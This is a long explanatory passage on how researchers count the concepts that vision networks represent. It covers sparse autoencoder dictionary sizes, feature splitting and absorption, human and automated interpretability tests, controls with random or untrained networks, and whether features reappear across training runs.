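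They also trained SAEs directly on pictures of handwritten digits and compared SAEs that had the same reconstruction error. Small dictionaries had entries for dots and fragments, and very large ones had entries that looked like whole digits from the collection. A medium-sized dictionary gave the shortest code, and its entries looked like pen strokes that several digits share. People would probably choose strokes too, but the dictionary with the shortest code is not guaranteed to have the most recognisable entries.

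The idea is older than SAEs. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) applied it to dictionaries in general and included the model's own description length. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) uses a similar penalty in training, where each entry adds its largest activation across the dataset to the loss and an entry that is never active adds nothing. The analyst still has to set an acceptable error or the weight of each penalty, and this choice affects the number of entries.

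The fourth rule is to make too many clusters and prune the small ones, as ACE and the Visual Concept Connectome do. It assumes that surplus clusters will be small. If k-means divides a common pattern such as sky into five large clusters, pruning keeps all five but may remove a rare, recognisable pattern.

### Splitting, composition and absorption

Feature splitting happens when one entry in a small dictionary becomes several narrower entries in a larger one. For example, "dog face" might become "terrier face", "hound face" and "puppy face", which raises the number of candidate concepts from one to three. People may recognise all three, so checking whether people recognise each entry may not remove the extra ones. Whether three is too many depends on whether the analyst wants to count dog faces as one concept or count each kind separately.

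Composition happens when one dictionary entry combines concepts that can occur separately. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six entries, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary because fewer entries are active, and the count rises from six to nine although there are no new colours or shapes.

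Composition can also lower the count. Klotz and colleagues looked at the entry that best matched "sports ball" in one of their dictionaries. The four pictures that activated it most were all about tennis, but one had no visible ball. If a ball and a tennis court share an entry and neither has its own, the two concepts count as one candidate.

One criterion for adding a combined entry is whether it reduces the description length. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare a dictionary with two entries to one with three, where the third is for both things together. Suppose 20 per cent of pictures show something red and 20 per cent show a truck. A separate yes-or-no code for each takes 1.44 bits per picture. The alternative has entries for "red truck", "red but no truck" and "truck but not red". If red things and trucks occur independently, red trucks appear in 4 per cent of pictures and the three entries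 take 1.51 bits, so two entries are better. If red trucks appear in 15 per cent of pictures, perhaps because the collection has many fire engines, the three entries take only 1.18 bits. Three entries are then better, so the count for the same network depends on which pictures are used.

Absorption affects concepts that form a hierarchy, where one appears only when the other does. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used a small simulation to show how it arises. They made four perpendicular features and trained an SAE with four entries. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, the entry for feature 1 contained the directions of both, and the entry for feature 0 did not activate whenever feature 1 was present.

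The same could happen with stripes and zebras. Every zebra has stripes, so a "zebra" entry can include the stripe direction, and the "stripes" entry can stay inactive on zebras. The reconstruction is equally good and uses one active entry instead of two. This absorption can happen even in a dictionary of exactly the right size, because "zebra" already has an entry. A combined "red truck" entry would need an extra place, because red cars and blue trucks still need entries.

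The number of entries is still two, and people who saw shirts and awnings would still recognise stripes, but they would wrongly expect the entry to respond to a zebra. In the extreme case, zebras, tigers, flags and deckchairs all have their own entries, and each absorbs the stripes. The general entry then has nothing left to respond to, and "stripes" may disappear from the count although the network represents it.

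Chanin and colleagues tested several hundred language-model SAEs and found absorption in all of them. One entry seemed to detect words beginning with S but did not activate on "short", where a separate entry carried the first-letter information. Changing the size or sparsity of the SAE helped somewhat but did not solve the problem. There is no comparable survey for image models, though the simulation does not depend on text.

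### Merging near-duplicates

An analyst can deliberately make a large dictionary and then merge the duplicates, usually by the cosine similarity of their directions. The resulting count depends on the similarity threshold and on whether two dissimilar directions can be merged because both are similar to a third. Suppose three directions in a plane lie at 0, 40 and 80 degrees. Neighbours have a similarity of 0.77, and the two outer directions have a similarity of 0.17. With a threshold of 0.7, the count is one if such indirect merging is allowed and two if every pair in a group must meet the threshold.

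- With a threshold of 0.7 and chains allowed, all three merge into one concept.
- With a threshold of 0.7 for every pair in a group, there are two concepts.
- With a threshold of 0.8, there are three.

Leask and colleagues tested whether an entry in a larger dictionary was new by inserting it into a smaller SAE and measuring the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the entry carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, and if it rose, the smaller SAE already had that information and was now adding it twice. On GPT-2, most entries whose similarity to every existing entry was below 0.7 lowered the error. For a second language model they set the threshold at 0.4, so a merging threshold chosen for one network can't be assumed to work for another.

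Each time Leask and colleagues enlarged the dictionary, some of the added entries captured information the smaller SAE had missed, while others gave a finer description of information it had already captured. One could therefore count only the entries that add information, but this would not settle what the basic units are. When they trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, an entry for Einstein, which a person would surely recognise as one concept, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

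They conclude that there is probably no single correct dictionary size, and suggest trying several and choosing one that suits the task.

### Dictionary sizes and human annotations

In a June 2026 study, Klotz and colleagues asked which dictionary sizes give entries that match human labels. They trained four types of SAE on vectors from CLIP and DINOv2, with one vector per picture. The labels covered 312 attributes of birds, such as throat colour, and 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes. Because the study relies on a fixed label list, it can compare dictionaries but misses any concept that nobody annotated.

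Their matching procedure allows several entries to stand for one label. It treats each entry as simply on or off for each picture, and builds a group of entries step by step:

1. Choose the entry that best matches the pictures with the label, with more weight on avoiding false alarms than on finding every picture.
2. Set aside the pictures this entry covers.
3. Choose the entry that best matches the remaining pictures, and count the group as on if any member is on.
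4. Stop when another entry no longer improves the match, or when the group has three members.

Suppose pictures 1 to 6 out of ten show a striped belly. Entry A is on for pictures 1 to 4, B for 4 to 6 and C for 1 to 3. The procedure chooses A first. A's F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, is 2 × 4/(4 + 6) = 0.8. The procedure then adds B, which covers the remaining pictures, 5 and 6, and the combined score rises to 1. It leaves out C because A already covers pictures 1 to 3.

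Larger dictionaries offer more chances of an accidental match. Shi and colleagues mention SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points but still scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. To correct for accidental matches, Klotz and colleagues ran the same matching on an untrained SAE of each size and subtracted its score. The untrained score rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 entries, so without this correction large dictionaries would have looked better than they were.

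A match may also come from things that merely appear together, such as balls and tennis courts. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute at a time. They made 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, in which a plain breast might become spotted, and 2,534 pairs of scenes, in which one kind of object disappears. The perturbation score (TAPAScore) is:

average change in the entries for the added attribute − average change in the entries for the removed attribute

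For each picture pair, the change is 1 if the group of entries switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 otherwise. Suppose that in 100 pairs the "spotted" group switches on 40 times and off 5 times, so its average change is 0.35. The "plain" group switches on 10 times and off 30 times, so its average change is −0.20. The score is the difference, 0.35 − (−0.20) = 0.55. For the scenes, where nothing is added, only the second term counts. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero.

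These are the results for the bird pictures with CLIP:

| Type of SAE | Size with the best corrected match | Perturbation score as size grows |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 512 | rises and falls with the match |
| Matryoshka | 256 | rises and falls with the match |
| TopK | 2,048 | peaks early, then falls sharply |
| JumpReLU | still rising at 4,096 | stays roughly level |

The SAE types differ in how they limit the active entries, and a Matryoshka SAE also trains nested dictionaries of several sizes together. On the everyday scenes, the match levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 entries. Beyond that, the perturbation score fell for three of the four types, though for JumpReLU it did not fall until 4,096 entries. Matryoshka's perturbation score was highest at 2,048.

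Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate sizes offer the best compromise. The fall in the perturbation score is good evidence that some large dictionaries match labels for the wrong reasons. But the best size ranged from a few hundred to a few thousand, and the decline was milder with DINOv2. On birds, the Matryoshka SAE did best on the perturbation test at the largest sizes. The choice of labels must also affect the result. One group of entries matched to "orange upperparts" also responded to birds with orange underparts, which counts as an error here but would be correct if the label were just "orange".

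In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) reached a similar compromise with a less demanding test. They trained SAEs on networks that outline tumours in brain scans, with 8, 16 or 32 entries per neuron. With 8, the entries were broad and hard to interpret. With 32, features split and many more entries were dead (never active). They chose 16 as the best balance between reconstruction, active entries and interpretability. For a layer of 100 neurons, that setting would give 1,600 entries, and the other two would give half or twice as many.

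### The effective number of features

Instead of choosing a dictionary size and counting the entries, an analyst can weight each entry by how much the network uses it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, add up each SAE entry's activations over many inputs and divide by the total for all entries. This gives the entry's share, pᵢ. The effective number of features is then:

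F = e^H, where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is the entropy of the shares. Five entries with equal shares give F = 5. If the shares are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, H is 0.347 + 0.322 + 3 × 0.230 = 1.36, and F is about 3.9. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons the layer would need to carry the same features without interference.

They checked the measure on 100 toy models, each of which compressed 20 known features into 5 neurons. First they calculated a reference value from each model's weights, which show directly how the features share the neurons. Then they trained an SAE with 40 entries on the activations alone and calculated F from it. The two values had a correlation of 0.94. This is good evidence that an SAE can rank layers by how many features they use. It is weaker evidence that F is the true count, because two measures can be highly correlated without being equal.

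F is useful because it may stop growing even as the dictionary grows. Bereska and colleagues compare the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer with a finer ruler. They trained SAEs of increasing size on a network with 64 neurons and a task with a limited number of meaningful features. F levelled off when the penalty on activity was at least 0.1. With a penalty of 0.01 it kept growing at every size they tried, and with a penalty of 10 nearly all the features disappeared. The choice of dictionary size therefore matters less, but the analyst has to choose a suitable penalty.

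F measures use, and a pattern can be easy to recognise but rarely used. Suppose ten entries have equal shares and the analyst adds an eleventh, for watermarks, with a share of 0.001. A person might recognise it at once, but F rises only from 10 to about 10.06. An entry that nobody can interpret raises F just as much as a clear one with the same share. In one layer of a small language model, 21,000 entries were active and F was 5,600, but neither number measures how many entries a person could recognise.

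F also still changes when an entry splits. If the entry with a share of 0.5 in the earlier example splits into two equal entries, F rises from 3.9 to 5.5. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F to compare networks under identical settings, not as a literal count.

### Animals, dogs and breeds

If concepts are nested, there may be a natural number at each level but none overall. In the example with eight pictures, if the analyst merges any groups whose closest members are within a chosen distance of each other, there are eight groups when that distance is below 1, four from 1 up to 3, two from 3 up to 15, and one from 15 up. The count stays at four and then at two over a range of distances, so both are properties of the data. Choosing between them requires a reason from outside the data, such as whether the analyst wants to know about dogs or breeds.

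Other concepts, such as curves at different angles, may have no such steps. The count would then change gradually with the threshold, and any single number would be arbitrary.

A curve of the count against the dictionary size or merging threshold shows whether there is a natural level of division. A flat stretch is evidence of one, and the longer the stretch, the less the analyst's choice matters. Doumanoglou and colleagues' three results for ResNet18 form a short curve of this kind, with no flat stretch. The average quality of the candidates cannot replace such a curve, since Klindt and colleagues' interpretability index hardly changed with K.

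The alternative is to report a tree. "Dog face" would be one branch with terriers, hounds and puppies below it, and the earlier invented list of eight distinct concepts would have eight branches and ten end points. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that SAEs could also have this structure, with each entry allowed to be active only if its parent is. This can also shorten the code. If 20 per cent of pictures show an animal and 5 per cent show a bird, two independent entries take 1.01 bits per picture. If the code includes an entry for birds only when there is an animal, the two take 0.88 bits.

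A tree works well for animals, dogs and dog breeds, but a zebra belongs under both "animal" and "striped", and a red truck under both "red" and "truck". In such cases the analyst has to allow several parents or go back to a curve. A curve takes more work, because people have to judge a new set of candidates at each dictionary size. With a tree, they can judge the finest groups once, and the analyst can add up their answers at any level, provided that an answer of "terrier" also counts as recognising a dog.

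## Testing whether people recognise what was found

Without a label list, if someone looks at a candidate's pictures and writes "shiny things", there is no official answer to check that against. The usual solution is to ask participants to predict which new pictures will activate the candidate. Someone who has understood the candidate should be able to do this, and an analyst can always check the predictions by measuring the activations.

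### Learning from examples or from a description

*Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) builds two tests on this idea. A group of pictures is learnable if people can pick out other members after seeing some examples, and describable if they can do so from a short written description instead.

Their groups came from two networks trained without labels, SeLa and MoCo. SeLa sorts pictures into 3,000 groups as part of its training. MoCo only produces vectors, so the researchers used k-means to sort these into 3,000 groups as well.

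In the learnability test, a participant saw ten pictures from a group and two new ones, and chose which of the two belonged to the group. In the describability test, a written description replaced the ten pictures. Guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy in both tests. Each group had 20 questions, and three people answered each question.

To compare the groups with ordinary labels, Laina and colleagues sorted them by purity, which is 1 if all the pictures in a group have the same ImageNet label and lower if the labels are mixed. They tested ten groups from each of seven purity ranges. In a harder version of the learnability test, the wrong picture came from the most similar other group instead of a random one. These are some of the results for SeLa, in per cent correct:

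| Purity | Learnable | Learnable, similar alternative | Describable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 84.2 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 94.2 | 60.0 | 95.3 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 99.7 | 63.2 | 97.0 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 98.8 | 72.2 | 98.8 |
| ImageNet's own classes | 99.0 | not tested | 95.6 |

The middle rows matter most for counting because people learned these groups almost perfectly, even though they match no single ImageNet label. A fixed list would have missed or misnamed them. For example, SeLa had a separate group for beach volleyball, while ImageNet has only "volleyball".

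In the least pure groups, people did better with a description than with examples. Laina and colleagues explain that a phrase like "low quality photo" can be clearer than a few such photos. A candidate that fails the learnability test may therefore still be recognisable.

The harder version comes closer to testing whether concepts are distinct. Suppose SeLa has three groups of terriers. Each would pass the ordinary test, because people can easily tell terriers from random pictures, and the count would rise by three. If people can't tell the three groups apart, the analyst has a good reason to merge them. SeLa probably splits many concepts this way, since it uses 3,000 groups for pictures that have 1,000 labels.

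Each percentage for SeLa is based on 600 answers, and the published 95 per cent interval for the 71.8 per cent result runs from 68.0 to 75.4. The calculation treats the 600 answers as independent, although they concern only ten groups. Another ten groups from the same range could easily give a result outside that interval.

### Forced-choice experiments

The same kind of question works for single neurons. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people pictures that activated a neuron of InceptionV1 very strongly or very weakly, and asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Some participants saw real photographs as examples, while others saw synthetic pictures that a program had optimised to activate the neuron.

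With real photographs as examples, people chose correctly 92 per cent of the time, and with synthetic pictures 82 per cent. Without any examples they were correct close to 50 per cent of the time, so they could not work out the answer from the two new photographs alone. Barez and colleagues define the utility of an explanation as the probability of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the probability without it. The real photographs therefore had a utility of about 42 percentage points, and the synthetic pictures about 32.

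This first experiment had only ten participants. In a second, with 23, experts on such networks did no better than other people. The second experiment also varied the number of examples, and accuracy was 73 per cent with a single strongly activating photograph. A neuron could therefore pass or fail depending on how many examples the analyst shows.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the test on 767 neurons from nine networks (*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, 2023). About 30 people judged each neuron. Average accuracy with real photographs was around 80 per cent for all nine networks, and neither larger networks nor larger training sets improved it. The two most modern designs, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, did worse than InceptionV1, which was then almost ten years old. All nine networks are old now, so the ranking is mainly of historical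 interest.

The same average score can come from different numbers of recognisable neurons. An average of 80 per cent could mean that people score 80 per cent on every neuron, or that they score 100 per cent on three fifths of the neurons and 50 per cent on the rest by guessing. Counting the recognisable neurons therefore requires a score for each neuron and a pass mark. If 30 people judge each neuron and the pass mark is 20 correct answers, a neuron that nobody understands still passes about 5 per cent of the time, so about 38 out of 767 such neurons would pass by luck.

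### A program that takes the test

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing every neuron in InceptionV1, about seven thousand, would cost around 25,000 dollars. A year later, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, had a program answer the questions instead. It uses DreamSim, a model of how similar two pictures look to people. For each new picture, the program calculates:

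Δ = average similarity to the strong examples − average similarity to the weak examples

Suppose the correct picture has similarities of 0.60 and 0.30, so its Δ is 0.30, and the wrong one has similarities of 0.35 and 0.40, so its Δ is −0.05. The program chooses the picture with the higher Δ, and its confidence depends on the gap between the two Δ values, which is 0.35 here. The neuron's score is the average probability that the program gives to the correct picture over 20 questions.

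The scores correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy on individual neurons. Because only about 30 people had judged each neuron, even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82. The team then used the program to predict which 42 untested neurons in each of two networks people would find easiest and which 42 they would find hardest. Answers from 236 new participants supported the predictions, which is more convincing than a good fit to old answers.

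This made it possible to score over 70 million neurons in 835 networks. Average scores per network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower. In the networks whose neurons varied most, the scores had two peaks, one of them only slightly above 0.5, and the gap between the peaks is a natural place for a pass mark. The other networks had a single peak, so any pass mark would divide a continuous range of scores.

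Similarity is still only a substitute for recognition. People would quickly understand a candidate that responds to sleeping animals of any species, but DreamSim may rate the pictures as dissimilar. The opposite error can happen too. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduced computed scores for how clear a concept is and how many meanings it mixes, and found that they often did better than the human participants in its user studies. If a program accepts candidates that people don't recognise, its count of recognisable concepts is too high.

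Researchers can also score people's free descriptions by how closely they agree. In a blinded pilot, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* showed four people and two AI models sets of four generated pictures for each of 100 SAE features. The raters wrote a short description and rated the clarity of the shared concept from 1 to 4. The study then measured how close the descriptions were in CLIP's text space, which requires no label list. Agreement is weaker evidence than correct prediction, because six raters could all write "animal" for a feature that responds only to wet fur.

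### The autointerpretability score

Researchers working on language models had already automated both the description and the test. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which one model writes an explanation of a feature, a model uses it to make predictions, and the accuracy of those predictions is the score. OpenAI introduced the approach in 2023. EleutherAI later made it about 150 times cheaper, partly by asking only whether a text activates the feature instead of how strongly.

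In September 2026, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted the score to sparse autoencoders for images:

1. They train an SAE on the vectors of image patches.
2. They divide each picture into a 4 by 4 grid, and a captioning model describes the textures, shapes and colours in each square.
3. For one SAE entry, they take the ten pictures that activate it most. A language model reads the captions and activations for five of these and states the common concept in a sentence.
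4. A language model then reads this sentence and the captions for ten other pictures, namely the remaining five and five random ones. It predicts the activation in each of the 160 squares, on a scale from 0 to 10.
5. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations.

A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and 0 means no linear relationship. If the real activations of four squares are 0, 2, 8 and 10 and the model predicts 0, 5, 5 and 10, the correlation is 0.86.

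Chiaburu and colleagues tested 27 combinations of SAE type, network and picture collection. The average score per combination ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. When they shuffled the captions for one SAE, its score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions carry information about what activates the entries.

A score may be low because the captions leave out the relevant detail, or because the language model writes a poor explanation or makes poor predictions from a good one. Most of the explanations used rather generic words. The scores also can't give a total for the dictionary's 12,288 entries, because the team scored only the 200 with the highest average activation among those active often enough, rather than a random sample.

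#### The user study

Chiaburu and colleagues gave people the same task with two SAE entries, one for branches and one for water, to see whether the score matches human judgement. Of 21 participants, 16 gave usable answers. Participants looked at five pictures with the activations marked, described the concept, and then predicted whether the activations in ten new pictures would be low, medium or high.

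The language model predicted better than the average participant, with correlations of 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. Six of the 20 new pictures did not activate the entry, which left 14 for comparing people with the model. People and the model tended to do well on the same pictures, with a correlation of 0.62, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

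The study shows that the procedure can work on clear concepts. But it tested only two entries, and most people could name both, so it can't show whether the score separates recognisable entries from unrecognisable ones. Counting recognisable concepts requires that separation, so a larger study should include many entries that people find confusing.

#### Disagreement between the metrics

Chiaburu and colleagues also compared the score with six common measures of SAE quality, such as reconstruction accuracy, sparsity and the highest similarity between any two directions. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation above 0.6 or below −0.6, and none included the autointerpretability score. Two of those three correlations had the opposite sign to what the linear representation hypothesis would suggest.

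All the SAEs reconstructed their vectors well, so good reconstruction did not guarantee a good score. The comparison uses averages over whole dictionaries, so two measures could still agree about which entries within one dictionary are clear. But an analyst who uses one of these measures as a stand-in for recognition can't assume that another would give a similar count.

### The monosemanticity score

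One of the six measures, the monosemanticity score, is meant to show whether the pictures that activate an entry resemble one another. Another network measures the similarity Sᵢⱼ of every two pictures i and j. If aᵢ is the entry's activation on picture i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and there are n pictures, Chiaburu and colleagues calculate:

MS = Σ aᵢ aⱼ Sᵢⱼ ÷ n(n − 1), summed over all pairs with i ≠ j

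The score involves no description or prediction. But in this form it is too low for entries that activate on few pictures, because it divides by the number of all pairs, including those that don't activate the entry. For example, a perfect zebra detector might have an activation of 1 on ten zebra pictures and 0 on 90 others. Even if the ten pictures were identical, with a similarity of 1, it would score only 90/9,900, or 0.009. An entry with an activation of 1 on all 100 pictures, whose average similarity is 0.3, would score 0.3. Dividing by the sum of the weights aᵢaⱼ instead would give the zebra detector 1 and leave the other entry at 0.3.

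This may partly explain why the two scores disagree. In each of the four DINOv2 layers that Chiaburu and colleagues compared, the original neurons scored higher than the SAE's entries on monosemanticity but lower on autointerpretability. Pach and colleagues, who introduced the monosemanticity score, checked it in an experiment with people, but on SAEs for whole pictures instead of patches.

### Automatic names

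Naming thousands of candidates by hand is slow, so several methods do it automatically. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained an SAE on CLIP. They named each dictionary direction with the word whose CLIP vector was closest to it, choosing from the 20,000 most frequent English words.

Each direction gets the name of the word closest to it, even if people can't recognise a concept in it. Rao and colleagues therefore asked people whether the pictures that activated a direction most strongly shared a concept and, separately, whether the name fitted it. Directions far from every word tended to have less consistent pictures, and some matched no concept people could make out. Other directions had consistent pictures but the wrong name.

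The vocabulary also affects how many concepts seem distinct. Two directions were both named "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added these phrases to the vocabulary, each direction got its own name. When they removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon". An analyst who merges candidates with the same name would count one concept with the original vocabulary and two with either altered one, so the method reintroduces a fixed list when it names candidates.

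Language models write more fluent names, but these can be incomplete too. In an example from Chiaburu and colleagues, a language model described an SAE entry as responding to green vegetation. Its input had included a caption about a blue sky with white clouds, where the activation was 6 out of 10, the same as for a green leaf. The explanation still scored 0.76, far above average. Someone who read only the explanation would think they understood the entry, but wouldn't know that it also responds to the sky.

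A name is evidence that people recognise a group only if it helps them predict which pictures belong to it. Laina and colleagues tested automatic descriptions by giving them to participants in the describability test. Their program captioned every picture in a group and chose the caption most like the others in that group and least like those of other groups. With these captions, people scored 78.7 per cent on SeLa's least pure groups, compared with 84.2 per cent when people had written the descriptions. On all the other groups, they scored at least 93 per cent with the automatic captions.

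### Controls

#### Random directions

Random directions are an obvious control because they should fail the test. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar with language models. The researchers trained normal and restricted SAEs, then had one language model describe each of 200 entries and another use the description to judge which of 100 texts activated the entry.

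The normal SAE scored 0.90, where guessing gives 0.5. A version whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points scored 0.88. These similar scores are less damaging than they seem, because the constraint leaves plenty of room for learning. A direction of length 1 can satisfy it with a component of length 0.6 at right angles to its starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The SAE was also free to learn which texts should activate each entry.

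A stricter version froze the encoder's weights at random values, so training could change little about which texts activated an entry except the threshold. About 30 per cent of these entries still scored above 0.7, so a pass mark of 0.7 would count them as recognised.

#### Untrained networks

Another control applies the whole procedure to an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. Explanations for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained models in many settings, especially with larger models.

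The explanations were plausible because text has structure that random weights can preserve. If a word always enters the network as the same vector, some direction will respond to that word. When the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to roughly chance. Features in the random copies mostly responded to one or a few words and, unlike features in trained models, did not become more abstract in later layers.

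Results are similar for image networks. In the 2024 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, the neurons of an untrained ResNet-50 already scored above chance, and their pictures suggested that they depended heavily on colour. The average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training pictures, then declined for the rest of training, possibly because more complex detectors replaced simple ones.

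An untrained neuron that responds to blue is recognisable, and "blue" is a correct explanation of it. It belongs in the count if the analyst wants to know how many patterns people can recognise in the layer's activations. To count the concepts the network has learned, the analyst has to compare the list of concepts recognised before training with the list recognised after it, because subtracting the totals doesn't show which concepts are new. If people recognise 40 per cent of candidates before training and 70 per cent after it, training may have kept the original concepts and added others, or it may have replaced all the original ones.

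#### The whole range of activations

Most tests use the pictures that activate a candidate most strongly, which are a tiny part of what it responds to. In a collection of 1.2 million pictures, about 12,000 are in the top 1% of a neuron's activations.

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the forced-choice test on two networks, keeping the same examples but using less extreme new pictures. Even at the 99th percentile, accuracy dropped steeply when the examples were real photographs, and people were close to guessing when the examples were synthetic. Accuracy fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The neurons that people found easiest in the original test did not reliably stay easy.

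*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports a similar drop for text. Explanations scored significantly lower on random passages than on a mixture of random and strongly activating ones, although SAE features still did better than the alternatives. Purely random inputs have a drawback, because a rare feature may be inactive on nearly all of them. Korznikov and colleagues used 50 texts that activated the feature at various strengths and 50 that did not. The same design would suit pictures.

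### From a sample to a total

Testing every candidate in a large dictionary is rarely practical, so the analyst tests a random sample and scales up the result. Suppose a method produces 10,000 candidates, and people answer 20 forced-choice questions about each of 200 sampled candidates. A candidate passes if at least 14 answers are correct, and 140 candidates (70 per cent) pass. Scaling up directly would give 7,000 recognised concepts.

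The analyst has also included two kinds of control. Random directions pass 20 per cent of the time, so some of the 140 are probably false passes. Groups of pictures that show a known concept, such as bicycles, pass 95 per cent of the time, so the test also misses some recognisable candidates. If t is the true share of recognisable candidates, the share that passes should be:

0.95 × t + 0.20 × (1 − t) = 0.70

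Solving for t gives:

t = (0.70 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.67

The corrected total is about 6,700.

The standard error of 70 per cent in a sample of 200 is √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 200), or 0.032. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin of error of 0.064, and dividing by 0.75, as in the correction, raises this to 0.085. The total is then between about 5,800 and 7,500 if the two control rates are exact. If each rate comes from only 100 controls, the margin grows to about 0.10 and the range to between about 5,700 and 7,700. Testing more candidates narrows the range, but asking more people about the same 200 barely narrows it once each result is reliable.

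The choice of controls can matter more than the sampling error. The correction assumes that recognisable candidates are as easy for people to recognise as known concepts, but a known concept such as a bicycle is probably easier than most of what a network responds to. If recognisable candidates pass only 80 per cent of the time, the corrected share is 0.50 ÷ 0.60, or 83 per cent, and the total rises to 8,300. The controls would be better if they included subtle concepts, such as a blurred background or fur on one side of an edge.

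The pass mark moves the result too. Here are invented results for the same 200 candidates with three different marks:

| Correct answers needed, out of 20 | Candidates that pass | Random controls that pass | Known concepts that pass | Corrected share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 82% | 40% | 99% | 71% | 7,100 |
| 14 | 70% | 20% | 95% | 67% | 6,700 |
| 17 | 45% | 5% | 85% | 50% | 5,000 |

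Without the correction, the totals would run from 4,500 to 8,200, so the controls remove much of the effect of the pass mark. If every candidate were either as clear as a known concept or as meaningless as a random direction, the corrected share would be the same in every row, apart from sampling error. It falls here because many candidates are in between, clear enough for people to get 14 answers right but not 17. An analyst who finds this pattern should publish the whole table, since no single row is the correct one.

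All of these totals are counts of recognised concepts and may include many duplicates. A sample of 200 is a poor way to find duplicates, because if two of the 10,000 candidates both respond to dog faces, the chance that both are in the sample is about 1 in 2,500. To count distinct concepts, the analyst has to look for duplicates among all the candidates.

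## Repeating the count and estimating what was missed

A total such as 6,700 recognised concepts describes one dictionary from one training run. SAEs and k-means usually start from random values, so a second run on the same activations can give a different list. If two runs each find 1,000 distinct concepts but have only 300 in common, they have found 1,700 between them, and a third run would probably add more.

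### Matching two runs

Analysts usually compare runs by the cosine similarity of their directions. For each entry in one dictionary, they find the most similar entry in the other, and count the entry as found again if the similarity reaches a threshold. A common threshold is 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. An entry's reappearance rate is the share of other runs in which it is found again. Suppose the best matches for a "stripes" entry in four other runs are 0.91, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.88. Its rate is 3/4 with a threshold of 0.7 and 2/4 with 0.8.

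Under this rule, two entries in one run can have the same best match in another. Some studies avoid this by pairing entries one to one in the way that maximises total similarity.

### Ninety-six runs on one layer

The most thorough study of reappearance used a language model, so it shows how SAEs behave but not how many visual concepts recur. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, June 2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 entries, of which 64 were active for each token (a word or part of a word). All the runs used the same text in the same order and differed only in their initial weights.

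With a threshold of 0.7, the average reappearance rate was about 75 per cent, but few entries were close to this average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call an entry stable if its rate is at least 95 per cent and unstable if it is at most 5 per cent. In their comparison of SAE types on this layer, 52 per cent of the entries were stable and 10 per cent unstable. Another of their comparisons, apparently with the same settings, gives 45 and 8 per cent, so these shares are only accurate to within several percentage points.

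Gerasimov and colleagues switched off a random set of stable entries and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, to make up for the unstable ones being active less often. Switching off the stable entries made the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much worse, while switching off the unstable ones made them only slightly worse.

Unstable entries can still be easy to recognise. One was automatically described as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while a stable one responded to the phrase "no longer". Descriptions of unstable entries mentioned substrings 39 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for stable ones. Someone counting recognisable patterns might accept both kinds, and would then get a partly different list from every run.

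Repeating the run also helps catch entries that pass recognition tests even though the network has learned nothing. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic descriptions of the entries could still score highly, as Heap and colleagues had found, but few entries reappeared from run to run.

### Why a subspace can recur when its directions do not

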